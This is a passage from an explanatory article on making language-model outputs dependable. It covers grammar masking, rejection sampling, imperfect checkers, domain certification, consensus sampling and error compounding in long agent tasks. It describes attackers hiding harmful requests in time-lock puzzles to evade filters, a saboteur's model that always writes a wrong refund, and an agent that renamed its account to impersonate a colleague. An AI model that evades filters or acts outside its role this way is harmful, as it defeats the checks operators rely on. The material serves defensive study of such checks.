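OpenAI accepted few of these schemas but complied with every one it accepted. The open engines accepted far more but often failed. The test counted runs longer than 40 seconds as failures, along with invalid records, and these slow runs were the main problem for Outlines. The coverage figures are not strictly comparable, because the open engines ran with a small Llama model and OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model. On simpler schemas for calling functions, compliance was 98% for Guidance and 100% for OpenAI.

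One valid output doesn't prove that an engine would block every invalid one. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official test suite for JSON Schema, which contains examples of valid and invalid records for 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 of the groups, and Guidance did so in one. Some engines also blocked valid records. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, an engine's developers may deliberately leave a rule to the model, but then they should tell users.

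These figures date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since, but faults remain. When Li, Dong and colleagues ran a rival engine, llguidance, inside the serving program SGLang, one small Qwen model returned empty outputs and a Llama model drifted from English into other languages. For all these reasons, the shop should keep the comparison in its payment system even if the schema already contains the limit.

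### Valid calls and correct calls

The tests of XGrammar-2 show how much masking can achieve and how much it leaves to the model. Li, Dong and colleagues gave four Llama models a standard set of tasks in which the model has to call a tool, meaning another program, with the right arguments. They counted how many calls fitted the schema and how many were correct. The last column below is the difference between the two, the calls that were valid but wrong:

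| Model | Valid calls, without and with masking | Correct calls | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% → 100% | 6.1% → 32.8% | 16.0% → 67.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% → 100% | 33.1% → 77.8% | 7.6% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% → 100% | 59.5% → 80.9% | 7.5% → 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% → 100% | 45.6% → 86.4% | 6.3% → 13.6% |

With masking, every call the models produced was valid, and the largest model's correct calls nearly doubled. They increased because masking turned malformed calls into valid ones, which were correct about as often as the others. The model had not become better at choosing arguments, since about 88% of its valid calls were correct without masking and about 86% with it.

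The last column matters for safety because a valid call with the wrong amount goes through, while a malformed call fails harmlessly because the payment system can't read it. Masking more than doubled the share of calls that were both wrong and executable for the largest model, and more than quadrupled it for the smallest. Without masking, formatting errors stop some wrong payments by accident, so a shop that switches on constrained decoding needs another way to catch wrong amounts.

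### How much meaning a grammar can carry

Constraints on form can also prevent some errors of meaning. A program can be grammatical and still crash, for instance if it uses a variable that doesn't exist. Li, Rahili and Zhao at Netflix built an engine that blocks such errors while the model is writing. It records which variables exist at each point and what type of value each holds, and rewrites parts of the grammar to match. Where the program needs text, the grammar permits only expressions that produce text, including the names of recorded variables that hold text.

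Li, Rahili and Zhao tried it on a computer game, *Dungeon Crawl Infinite*, in which a model invents new abilities for the player's character during play. The model writes these abilities as scripts in a restricted version of Lua, which has no recursive functions and limits how often a loop can repeat. No programmer sees the code before it runs. The researchers proved that, under these restrictions, every finished script will stop and will run without errors in the game.

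This strong guarantee about behaviour comes entirely from rules about form, but it doesn't ensure that a script will finish. In 80 attempts, all of the method's failures were scripts that never ended because the model got stuck repeating valid code until it reached a limit of 1,500 tokens. The proof also doesn't cover whether an ability is fun or matches its description, which another model judged on a scale of 1 to 100. With retries allowed after errors, unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, had slightly more scripts in the top band than the constrained system, 38 against 33.

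The refund shop can use the same idea without a special language. A fixed limit of $200 is crude, because a customer who paid $80 should never get $150 back. Before the model starts writing, an ordinary program can look up the order and put 80 into the schema as the maximum for that request. The model then can't exceed that number, but the number is only correct if the order database is, and the customer's message must not be able to change it. Making a new schema for each request used to be slow, because older engines prepared the whole grammar in advance. In one comparison by Li, Dong and colleagues, this preparation took more than a second with the original XGrammar and about 10 milliseconds with XGrammar-2.

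The simplest way to forbid an action through the grammar is to leave out its tool. If the schema lists "issue refund" and "refer to staff" as the only permitted actions, the assistant can't produce a valid call to "delete account". But many assistants mix ordinary text with tool calls. XGrammar-2 handles this by letting the model write freely until it produces the opening of a listed tool call, at which point the rules for that tool take effect. The model can still write the name of an unlisted tool as ordinary text. This has no effect as long as the program that carries out calls ignores it, so the protection comes from not connecting the tool. Limiting an agent's powers in this way matters most against attackers.

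### Do format rules make models reason worse?

Masking would not be worth using if it made the model choose worse amounts. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format rules lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter rules usually lowered them more. They tested models of that time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, strict formats often helped.

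Tam and colleagues found that on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. Most models scored almost as well as with free text when they answered in plain language first and then converted the answer to the required format.

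According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt argued in 2024 that poor prompts and badly made schemas had caused the decline. Geng's team reran the three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B and a schema that put the reasoning before the answer. Masking no longer lowered accuracy, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

The results were different on harder problems. Reddy and colleagues tested six models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and measured the effects of the schema and the mask separately. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and turning on the mask as well lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% with the schema in the prompt and 47.6% with masking. On the easier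 school problems, they found, like Geng and colleagues, that masking gave Llama-3.1-8B slightly more usable correct answers than a prompt that described the format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, proposes that the loss comes from forcing a model into the format before it has finished reasoning, which would explain both results. In Fan's tests on hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without a long JSON schema, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the schema. GPT-4o scored 17% with a schema that had room only for the answer, and 58.7%, about the same as in free text, with one that added a field for reasoning. Weaker models recovered 80% to 87% of the loss when they reasoned freely before writing the JSON.

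Some of the apparent damage came from the length limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 36 points under the long schema, but almost half of its answers had hit the limit. Quadrupling the limit reduced the loss to about 5 points. Raising it made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini, so truncation can't explain all of the damage. Fan tested formats set by prompts, JSON mode and tool calls, not token masking against a grammar. The evidence on masking comes from Reddy and colleagues, who tested only small models and not the leading commercial systems.

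### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues trace the loss to the feasible mass. In their example, a model has to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and reply only with a JSON record containing the answer. The model would normally begin with words such as "OK", so an opening brace has a very low probability. The mask forces the brace anyway, followed by the field name and the quotation marks. By the time the model reaches the answer, it is continuing text it would hardly ever have written, and it has done no working. It answers 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, instead of the correct answer, 14.

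Their remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has two stages. The model first writes an unrestricted draft, working through the problem in ordinary language. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the final record with the mask on. Because the draft already contains the solution, the model mostly has to copy it into the required form, so the permitted tokens are likely from the start. The grammar and the guarantee about the final record stay the same.

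On school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 15.2% with ordinary masking to 39.0% with a draft, and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. Accuracy improved for every combination of model and task that Reddy and colleagues tried. Writing the draft takes extra time, though a smaller model can handle the second stage.

Many current models reason before they answer, which has a similar effect if the schema applies only to the answer. When Fan let Claude Opus 4.7 think before answering competition problems, the gap between JSON and free text narrowed from 5.3 to 2.3 points, although neither gap was statistically significant. Anthropic advises developers to keep reasoning in this separate stage, because a schema field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. It suggests a field for a short explanation instead.

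Field order can still go wrong. OpenAI produces fields in the order of the schema, but Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If the shop lists an optional "explanation" first and a required "amount" second, the amount comes out first, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. Making both fields required keeps the explanation first.

The draft has no mask, so the assistant may write in it that the customer should get $900, or that it has already sent the money. The shop must therefore ensure that only the final record reaches the payment system, and that the customer doesn't receive the draft as a promise.

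## Rejection sampling: drawing again until an output passes a check

Unlike masking, rejection sampling doesn't change the model's choice at each token. The model writes a complete output, and a checker (a program, a model or a person) accepts or rejects it. If the output is rejected, the software discards it and draws another. Because the check is applied to the finished text, it can test things that are hard or impossible to write as a grammar, such as whether code runs.

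The strength of the guarantee depends on how often the checker makes mistakes. The simplest case is a checker that makes none, such as the refund shop's comparison with $200.

### A checker that never errs

Let $P(y)$ be the model's probability of writing the output $y$, and let $Z$ be the total probability of all allowed outputs. The software releases an allowed $y$ if it rejects some number of drafts, each with probability $1-Z$, and then draws $y$. Adding up the cases gives

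$$P(y) + (1-Z)P(y) + (1-Z)^2P(y) + \dots = \frac{P(y)}{Z}.$$

Rejection sampling makes every allowed output more likely by the same factor, $1/Z$, so an allowed output that was twice as likely as another allowed one is still twice as likely. The software makes $1/Z$ draws on average.

In the earlier example of a customer who keeps mentioning $900, $Z$ is 15.6%, so the shop needs about 6.4 draws per refund on average. It pays $50 and $80 in the same proportions as with masking, because each amount in that example is a single token.

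This only works if the drafts vary. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, the model would write 900 every time, so the software would never finish.

Real software has to limit the number of draws. A limit of 20 leaves 3.4% of such requests without an answer, and a limit of 50 leaves 0.02%. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *The Parser Already Knows* that rejection sampling with a fixed limit gives no formal guarantee of valid output. That is true if the software releases its last draft even though it failed the check. If the software sends the request to a member of staff instead, no released refund breaks the rule, and chance affects only whether the customer gets an automatic answer.

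For strict formats, the main obstacle is the number of draws needed. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, asked an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model for strings of balanced brackets and estimated that it had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid one unaided. Rejection sampling would therefore need about ten million drafts for each valid string.

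### How masking changes the odds

Masking avoids this waste, but it usually changes the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-bit strings that begin with 1.

Suppose the model picks each bit by a fair coin toss, as in Özgü and colleagues' version of the example. All 32 five-bit strings are then equally likely, and rejection sampling gives each of the 17 allowed strings a probability of 1/17. Masking allows either 0 or 1 as the first bit, so the model writes 0 half of the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and the other sixteen strings have a combined probability of 1/2.

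Park and colleagues also tried this grammar on a real model, Mixtral, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. The model produced one about 90% of the time without the mask but only 30% of the time with it, because the mask often forced it to output 00000.

The same thing happens in ordinary programming. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who wants to compute the rank of a matrix with a recent version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In that version, `linalg.matrix_rank` has replaced the old function, `matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44%, the new name 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something different, 0.20%. The mask lets the model write "matrix_", because some valid names begin that way, and then blocks "rank". The model has to complete the name some other way, and `matrix_power` ends up with a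 probability of 57.70%.

The shop's $90 refund came about in the same way, when the mask blocked the last digit of 900. Rejection sampling would have discarded the whole 900 and drawn again, most likely getting $50.

### The missing factor

The exact correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, $\pi(v \mid h)$ the model's probability for the next token $v$, and $c(h,v)$ the probability that the text ends up valid if the model adds $v$ and then continues without any mask. The next-token probabilities that reproduce rejection sampling are

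$$q^*(v \mid h) = \frac{\pi(v \mid h)\,c(h,v)}{\sum_u \pi(u \mid h)\,c(h,u)}.$$

In the five-bit example, a text that begins with 1 is certain to be valid, so $c = 1$. A text that begins with 0 is valid only if four more coin tosses all give 0, so $c = 1/16$. Multiplying each $c$ by 1/2 gives weights of 16/32 and 1/32, so the probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17. Masking uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with 1 whenever at least one valid ending exists, however unlikely.

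Nie and colleagues call $c$ the future validity, and prove that masking is exact at a given step only if all the permitted tokens have the same future validity. They measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It was 0.996 on the balanced brackets, where 1 is the maximum, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid records. Large errors can occur even with a simple grammar. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) construct a case with just two allowed outputs in which masking raises the probability of one from about 6% to 40%.

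$c$ is hard to compute because it depends on every way in which the text might continue. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it is hard even for a trivial model that picks every symbol with equal probability. For such a model and a fixed length, $c$ is the fraction of strings beginning with $v$ that are valid, so a fast way to compute it would also give a fast way to count the valid strings of a grammar. This counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient method. Computing $c$ is even harder for a language model, because the probability of its last token can depend on every earlier one.

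The difficulty disappears when the list of allowed outputs is short. The refund field has only 200 valid amounts, so the software can have the model compute the probability of each one, rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1, and draw from the list. Nie and colleagues did the equivalent for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid records and removed the distortion completely.

### Approximate corrections

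For larger formats, researchers estimate $c$ or correct for it indirectly. The most direct method is to let the model continue freely from each candidate token a few times and count the valid endings. On bracket strings with a toy model, Nie and colleagues used eight trial continuations per token and cut the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but this took about 86 model calls per position. An estimate that looks only one token ahead needs less computation, but it reduced the distance only to 0.359 and increased it on some JSON formats.

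Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns from earlier samples instead. It starts as plain masking, but after each output it records how much probability the mask blocked and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly. In the five-bit example, drawing 00000 once is enough to show that the model's strings starting with 0 are almost never valid. Larger grammars have far more dead ends, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to generate each error before it can avoid it. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per task from Mistral-7B. On one string-manipulation task, 1,588 of ASAp's programs were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where the estimates converged slowly, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363.

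A third approach, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several partial texts in parallel. The software extends each text by one masked token and multiplies its weight by the feasible mass, which is the share of the model's probability on tokens the mask allows. Occasionally it drops texts with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. Suppose that half of the partial texts in the five-bit example begin with 0. Each of their next four steps has a feasible mass of 1/2, so their weights fall to 1/16, while texts that begin with 1 keep a weight of 1. The share of 00000 is then 1/17, which is the correct value. The result is approximate when there are only a few texts.

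Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, combine this with rejection at the level of single tokens. The software draws one token and checks it. If the token is invalid, the software removes it from the list and draws again. It typically checks two or three tokens per step instead of a whole vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A second round of draws lets it estimate the feasible mass (the total probability of the valid tokens) without bias. On one task, this method took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, with similar accuracy. It also works with any checker that can judge an unfinished text.

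The table shows their accuracy on four tasks, with the seconds per example in brackets. The third column shows ordinary rejection sampling with a fixed budget of ten complete drafts.

| Task | No check | Token check only | Ten drafts, invalid ones discarded | Five weighted partial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% (0.8) | 56.9% (1.1) | 60.0% (2.8) | 60.8% (5.3) |
| JSON records | 68.3% (2.4) | 78.1% (3.8) | 84.5% (6.2) | 90.3% (10.5) |
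| Formal goals for a planner | 3.2% (1.1) | 18.0% (0.8) | 20.5% (4.6) | 52.8% (2.6) |
| Text patterns | 57.0% (0.1) | 99.3% (0.1) | 78.1% (0.3) | 99.0% (0.4) |

Drawing ten drafts did about as well as the elaborate method on database queries, in half the time. It did much worse on the planning task, probably because few unguided drafts were valid. The token check can fail on JSON because it catches some violations only when the record is complete.

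A plain mask can also let a text run out of space before it is finished. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, gave a Llama model 128 tokens for each JSON function call. With ordinary masking and four partial texts, about 95% of the calls were valid. This rose to 100% when the mask also blocked any token after which the call could no longer finish within the limit. Generation then took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask. When they added a small statistical model that estimates the chance of a valid ending, accuracy with four partial texts reached 70.5%, above the 69.7% that ordinary masking reached with sixteen. But the version that achieved this made generation about ten times slower.

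AdapTrack can backtrack, deleting part of a name it has already written. When the mask has blocked nearly everything the model was likely to write after "matrix_", AdapTrack recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps the word with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise goes back and picks another. In a test with functions that had moved to longer names, a Qwen model produced the right name 18.38% of the time with masking and 54.89% with backtracking. Across the four models tested, backtracking needed about 60% more model calls than masking in that setting. The gain was smaller on general programming problems, from 64.15% to 69.18% on one standard set.

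Before generation, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record which are valid, and train a very small model to predict $c$ from the candidate token and the state of the masking engine's existing parser. On a family of logic grammars, the simpler version of this predictor took 2.52 seconds per output, while masking took 2.97 and ASAp 16.62. It matched or beat masking on 12 of 14 grammars in how closely the outputs followed the model's own probabilities. On database queries, masking followed those probabilities most closely for one of the four queries tested, and ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output on the full query grammar.

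All of these methods aim to preserve the model's relative probabilities for the allowed outputs, which is useful only if the model gives good outputs higher probability. Park and colleagues found that ASAp and masking solved almost the same set of problems, even where ASAp's distribution was closer to the target. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to generate text under a grammar. On two tasks, the trained model used a single greedy pass and beat sampling methods that used ten partial texts. On one of these tasks, full sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for plain greedy decoding. The shop should therefore use a correction to avoid absurdities like the $90 refund, but not expect it to improve the assistant's judgement about who deserves a refund.

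### A checker that makes mistakes

No program can check without error whether a refund is deserved. Suppose that the shop uses a second model as a checker. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft is bad, $m$ the probability that the checker misses a bad draft, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm, in which it rejects a good one. A draft is bad and accepted with probability $pm$, and good and accepted with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. If the software redraws until the checker accepts, the share of released outputs that are bad is

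$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p = 1\%$, $m = 5\%$ and $f = 2\%$, this comes to 0.0005/0.9707, or about 0.05%, so the checker cuts the failure rate by a factor of almost 20. With $p = 50\%$ and the same checker, the failure rate is 0.025/0.515, or about 4.9%.

The shop may well have both kinds of request. An average of 1% could mean that every message carries a 1% risk. It could also mean that 2% of messages have a 50% risk and the rest have none, or that the assistant gets 1% of messages wrong every time. The formula has to be applied to each kind of message separately, and the results differ widely. For 100,000 requests a day, the expected numbers of wrong refunds are:

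| How the 1% is spread | No limit on redraws | At most three drafts | One draft, then staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 1% risk | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| 2% of messages have a 50% risk | 97 | 86 | 50 |
| 1% of messages always go wrong | 1,000 | 143 | 50 |

In the bottom row, unlimited redrawing makes the checker useless, because every draft for those 1,000 messages is wrong and the software keeps redrawing until the checker misses one, which takes 20 drafts on average. If the software instead sends a request to staff after the first rejection, the chance of releasing a wrong refund is at most $m$ for every message, however bad the model is at handling it. Staff then have to handle about 2,930 requests a day, most of them false alarms.

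The table assumes that $m$ is the same for every message and that the checker has a new chance to make a mistake on each draft. The second assumption fails for a deterministic checker, because once it has rejected a wrong refund, it will reject the same refund again. This makes redrawing less dangerous, but the software can't proceed while the assistant keeps producing that refund. The first assumption is more worrying, because messages that are hard for the assistant may also be hard for the checker, so $m$ can be highest where $p$ is highest.

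### Two schemes with proofs

The value of $m$ usually comes from tests, but a fraudster can look for drafts that the checker misses. Two proposals from 2025 replace the checker's judgement with a comparison of probabilities, which allows a proof.

Emde and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to stop an assistant built for one purpose from writing about something else when an attacker manipulates the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a second, smaller language model as a guide. Developers train the guide only on text from the intended domain, and it never sees the customer's message. For each draft $y$ of $N$ tokens, the software compares the main model's probability $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the message, with the guide's probability $G(y)$. It accepts the draft only if

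$$P(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer sets. After $T$ rejections it declines to answer.

On each try, the main model writes $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$, and the software can release $y$ only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ tries, the probability of releasing $y$ is therefore at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$. This bound does not depend on the message $x$, so it holds for every message an attacker could send.

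Suppose an attacker wants a particular 50-token text on a forbidden subject, and the guide gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/1,024 on average. With $k = 8$, a text passes the check if its probability per token under the main model is at most 256 times its probability per token under the guide. With five tries, the probability that the system outputs the attacker's text is therefore at most $5 \times (256/1024)^{50}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-30}$. An ordinary answer about refunds, whose tokens have an average probability of 1/32 under the guide, always passes.

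That tiny number applies to one exact wording. A forbidden message can have astronomically many wordings, and the sum of their bounds may exceed 1. The bound is also useless for very short outputs, because with the same numbers it is 5/4 for a single token, and no probability can exceed 1. The guarantee covers only text that is improbable in the domain. A promise to refund $900 looks much like any other sentence about refunds, so the guide would give it a fairly high probability. Emde and colleagues report that even a guide with limited language skills works, which reduces the computation needed, but its training data must be free of whatever the developer wants to forbid.

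Consensus sampling, which Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir proposed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), doesn't require anyone to describe the domain. It is meant for harms that inspection cannot reveal, such as a well-hidden flaw in a piece of code. The operator runs $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. (Here $k$ is a number of models, not a threshold.) In each round, the software does the following:

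1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an output $y$.
2. It has all $k$ models compute their probabilities of writing $y$.
3. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.

The algorithm gives no answer after $R$ rejections. In each round it picks a model at random, so its probability of drawing $y$ is the average of the probabilities that all $k$ models assign to $y$. Multiplying this by the probability of accepting $y$ gives the average of the $s$ lowest of those probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the $s$ safest models. The risk of a harmful output in one round is therefore at most the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and the risk over all rounds is at most $R$ times that.

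In an example with three models, two are safe, so $s = 2$, and a saboteur has made the third always write 900. The first safe model writes 50 70% of the time and 80 the other 30%. The second writes 50 60% of the time and 80 the other 40%. The two lowest probabilities for 900 are both zero, so the software never accepts it. In each round, the software has a 30% chance of releasing 50 and a 15% chance of releasing 80, so in about 5% of cases it has no answer after five rounds. If each safe model had a 0.1% chance of writing 900, the chance of releasing 900 within five rounds would be at most 0.5%.

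The scheme gives no protection if fewer than $s$ models are safe, for example because all of them learned the same flaw from similar data. The safe models must also give reasonably high probabilities to the same outputs. Two separately trained models may agree on a number but will rarely give similar probabilities to the same page of text, so the software would mostly decline to answer when outputs are long. In both schemes, the bound grows with the number of tries, for the same reason that redrawing is risky with an imperfect checker.

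### Limits of filters

Building a better checker would be simpler, but provably cannot always work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside a language model and use less computation than it does. It shows that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones for some models. The construction uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to open but the filter doesn't. A second result describes a setting in which filtering the outputs is also intractable.

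These results show that this weakness can exist. They don't show that every model has it, or that a filter fails if it has as much computing power as the model. They are still a serious obstacle for developers who hope to guard a powerful model with a small checker that needs little computing power. A checker that can't distinguish bad drafts from good ones accepts both equally often, so $m = 1 - f$. The formula above then gives a share of bad outputs equal to $p$, the same as without the checker.

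The $200 comparison avoids the problem because checking a number doesn't require recognising anyone's intentions. Domain certification and consensus sampling avoid it by using the models' own probabilities, which a text-only filter doesn't have, and by returning no answer when those probabilities don't justify releasing a draft.

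## Long tasks, repetition and voting

So far the shop's assistant has made one decision per request. To settle a complaint, an agent may have to read the message, find the order, look up the returns policy, work out an amount, write to the customer and update the accounts. Agents that write software can take thousands of steps. Even a small chance of error at each step can make a task that long fail almost every time.

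### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued from this that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, are "not controllable". Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 69-token answer has a 50% chance of being correct, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 23,000. If $e$ is reduced to 0.1%, the chance still falls to 50% at 693 tokens. LeCun concluded that fixing this requires a major redesign. He proposed systems that search for the actions that minimize an objective function, with safety rules as fixed terms in that function.

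The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: every token has the same error probability, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Miranda proposes an experiment to test them but reports no results. Other researchers have evidence on each assumption.

### Are errors constant, independent and permanent?

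Tokens differ greatly in how easily they go wrong. An email about a refund contains an amount, an order number and perhaps a promise, while most of its other words are almost automatic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates, one for the $k$ key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

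If a 1,000-token email has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never go wrong, the email is correct 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens, $k$, to grow more slowly than the total number, $n$, but they have not fitted their formula to data. Slower growth doesn't help an agent whose task consists of thousands of real decisions, because the probability of success still falls exponentially with $k$.

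Error rates can also rise during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, became more likely to make mistakes when the record of their own earlier turns contained mistakes. Their errors were therefore not independent, and they did worse on long tasks than a formula with a fixed $e$ would predict. But in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, accuracy at turn 100 was the same however many errors the record contained.

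The third assumption, that errors are permanent, is the weakest. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated websites and office programs. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. In one run, an agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site.

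The calculation changes if an agent can recover from its errors. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and an agent off track recovers with probability $r$. In the long run, the agent leaves the track as often as it returns, so it spends a share $r/(e+r)$ of its time on track. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, this long-run share is 91%, and it does not shrink as the task gets longer.

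A defender of LeCun could fairly reply that, by his definition, a mistake the model later corrects never took it outside the set of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards $e$. But $e$ is then much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and it need not stay constant. If it starts at 0.1% per token and halves every 100 tokens, the chance of a correct answer levels off at about 82%.

But agents don't recover from errors reliably. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one example of a missed chance to recover, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account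 "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

Asking a model to check its own reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably help either, and can make the reasoning worse, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. In one comparison in the survey, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, probably because the few it made were harder.

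LeCun is therefore right about long unchecked chains, especially if they include irreversible actions. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of LeCun's result. If each step has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of an unacceptable error, an output of $L$ steps is acceptable with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon L}$, where $e$ ≈ 2.718. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an error. Majumdar also shows that a perfect checker that corrects the text at intervals can slow the decay. This works best for code, where a program can often detect a fault from the nearby text, such as an unmatched bracket. Checking a poem partway through is harder because whether a line fits may depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

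### When the input doesn't determine the answer

Some failures have nothing to do with length. If a customer writes only "my lamp arrived broken", and the shop sells one lamp for $50 and another for $80, the message doesn't contain the right amount. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which the input reduces it. Suppose that the right refund could be $20, $50, $80 or $120, all equally likely. That is two bits of uncertainty, enough to choose among four options. The message rules out two of the amounts, which removes one bit, so the ceiling is 1/2. In this example, no model, however large, can be right more than half of the time, and neither can a clerk who sees only the message.

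Majumdar divides the gap below 100% into two parts. The resolvable part closes when the system gets more information, for example by looking up the order. The subjective part remains because the question has no single correct answer. If the shop asks for a "fair" goodwill payment and its managers disagree about what is fair, the system can't find the right amount in any database.

The ceiling depends on which answers count as the same. Nobody could predict the exact wording of an apology, because thousands of versions would be good, but a model can still write a good one. For code, Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, which raises the ceiling to 100% if the specification is complete. The shop should likewise apply the ceiling to the amount, not the wording of the email.

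### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the problem of long chains decades before language models. In 1952 lectures, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a computer could give dependable results if each of its components occasionally failed at random. He proposed redundancy, in which several components perform the same operation and the machine passes on the majority result.

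Suppose three components each give a wrong result 1% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

The machine has to take a vote after each operation, because by the end of a long calculation all three copies would probably have gone wrong somewhere. Von Neumann's voting components could fail too, which limited how reliable the whole machine could be. A system built on language models has an advantage because ordinary software can count the votes.

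Computers now use error correction in memory and communications, where stray faults sometimes flip a bit. Users can treat the result as deterministic even though the parts are not. So unreliable parts don't by themselves rule out a reliable system, but the calculation above holds only if the parts fail independently.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied redundancy to a language model. Its system, MAKER, played Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always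 failed with more.

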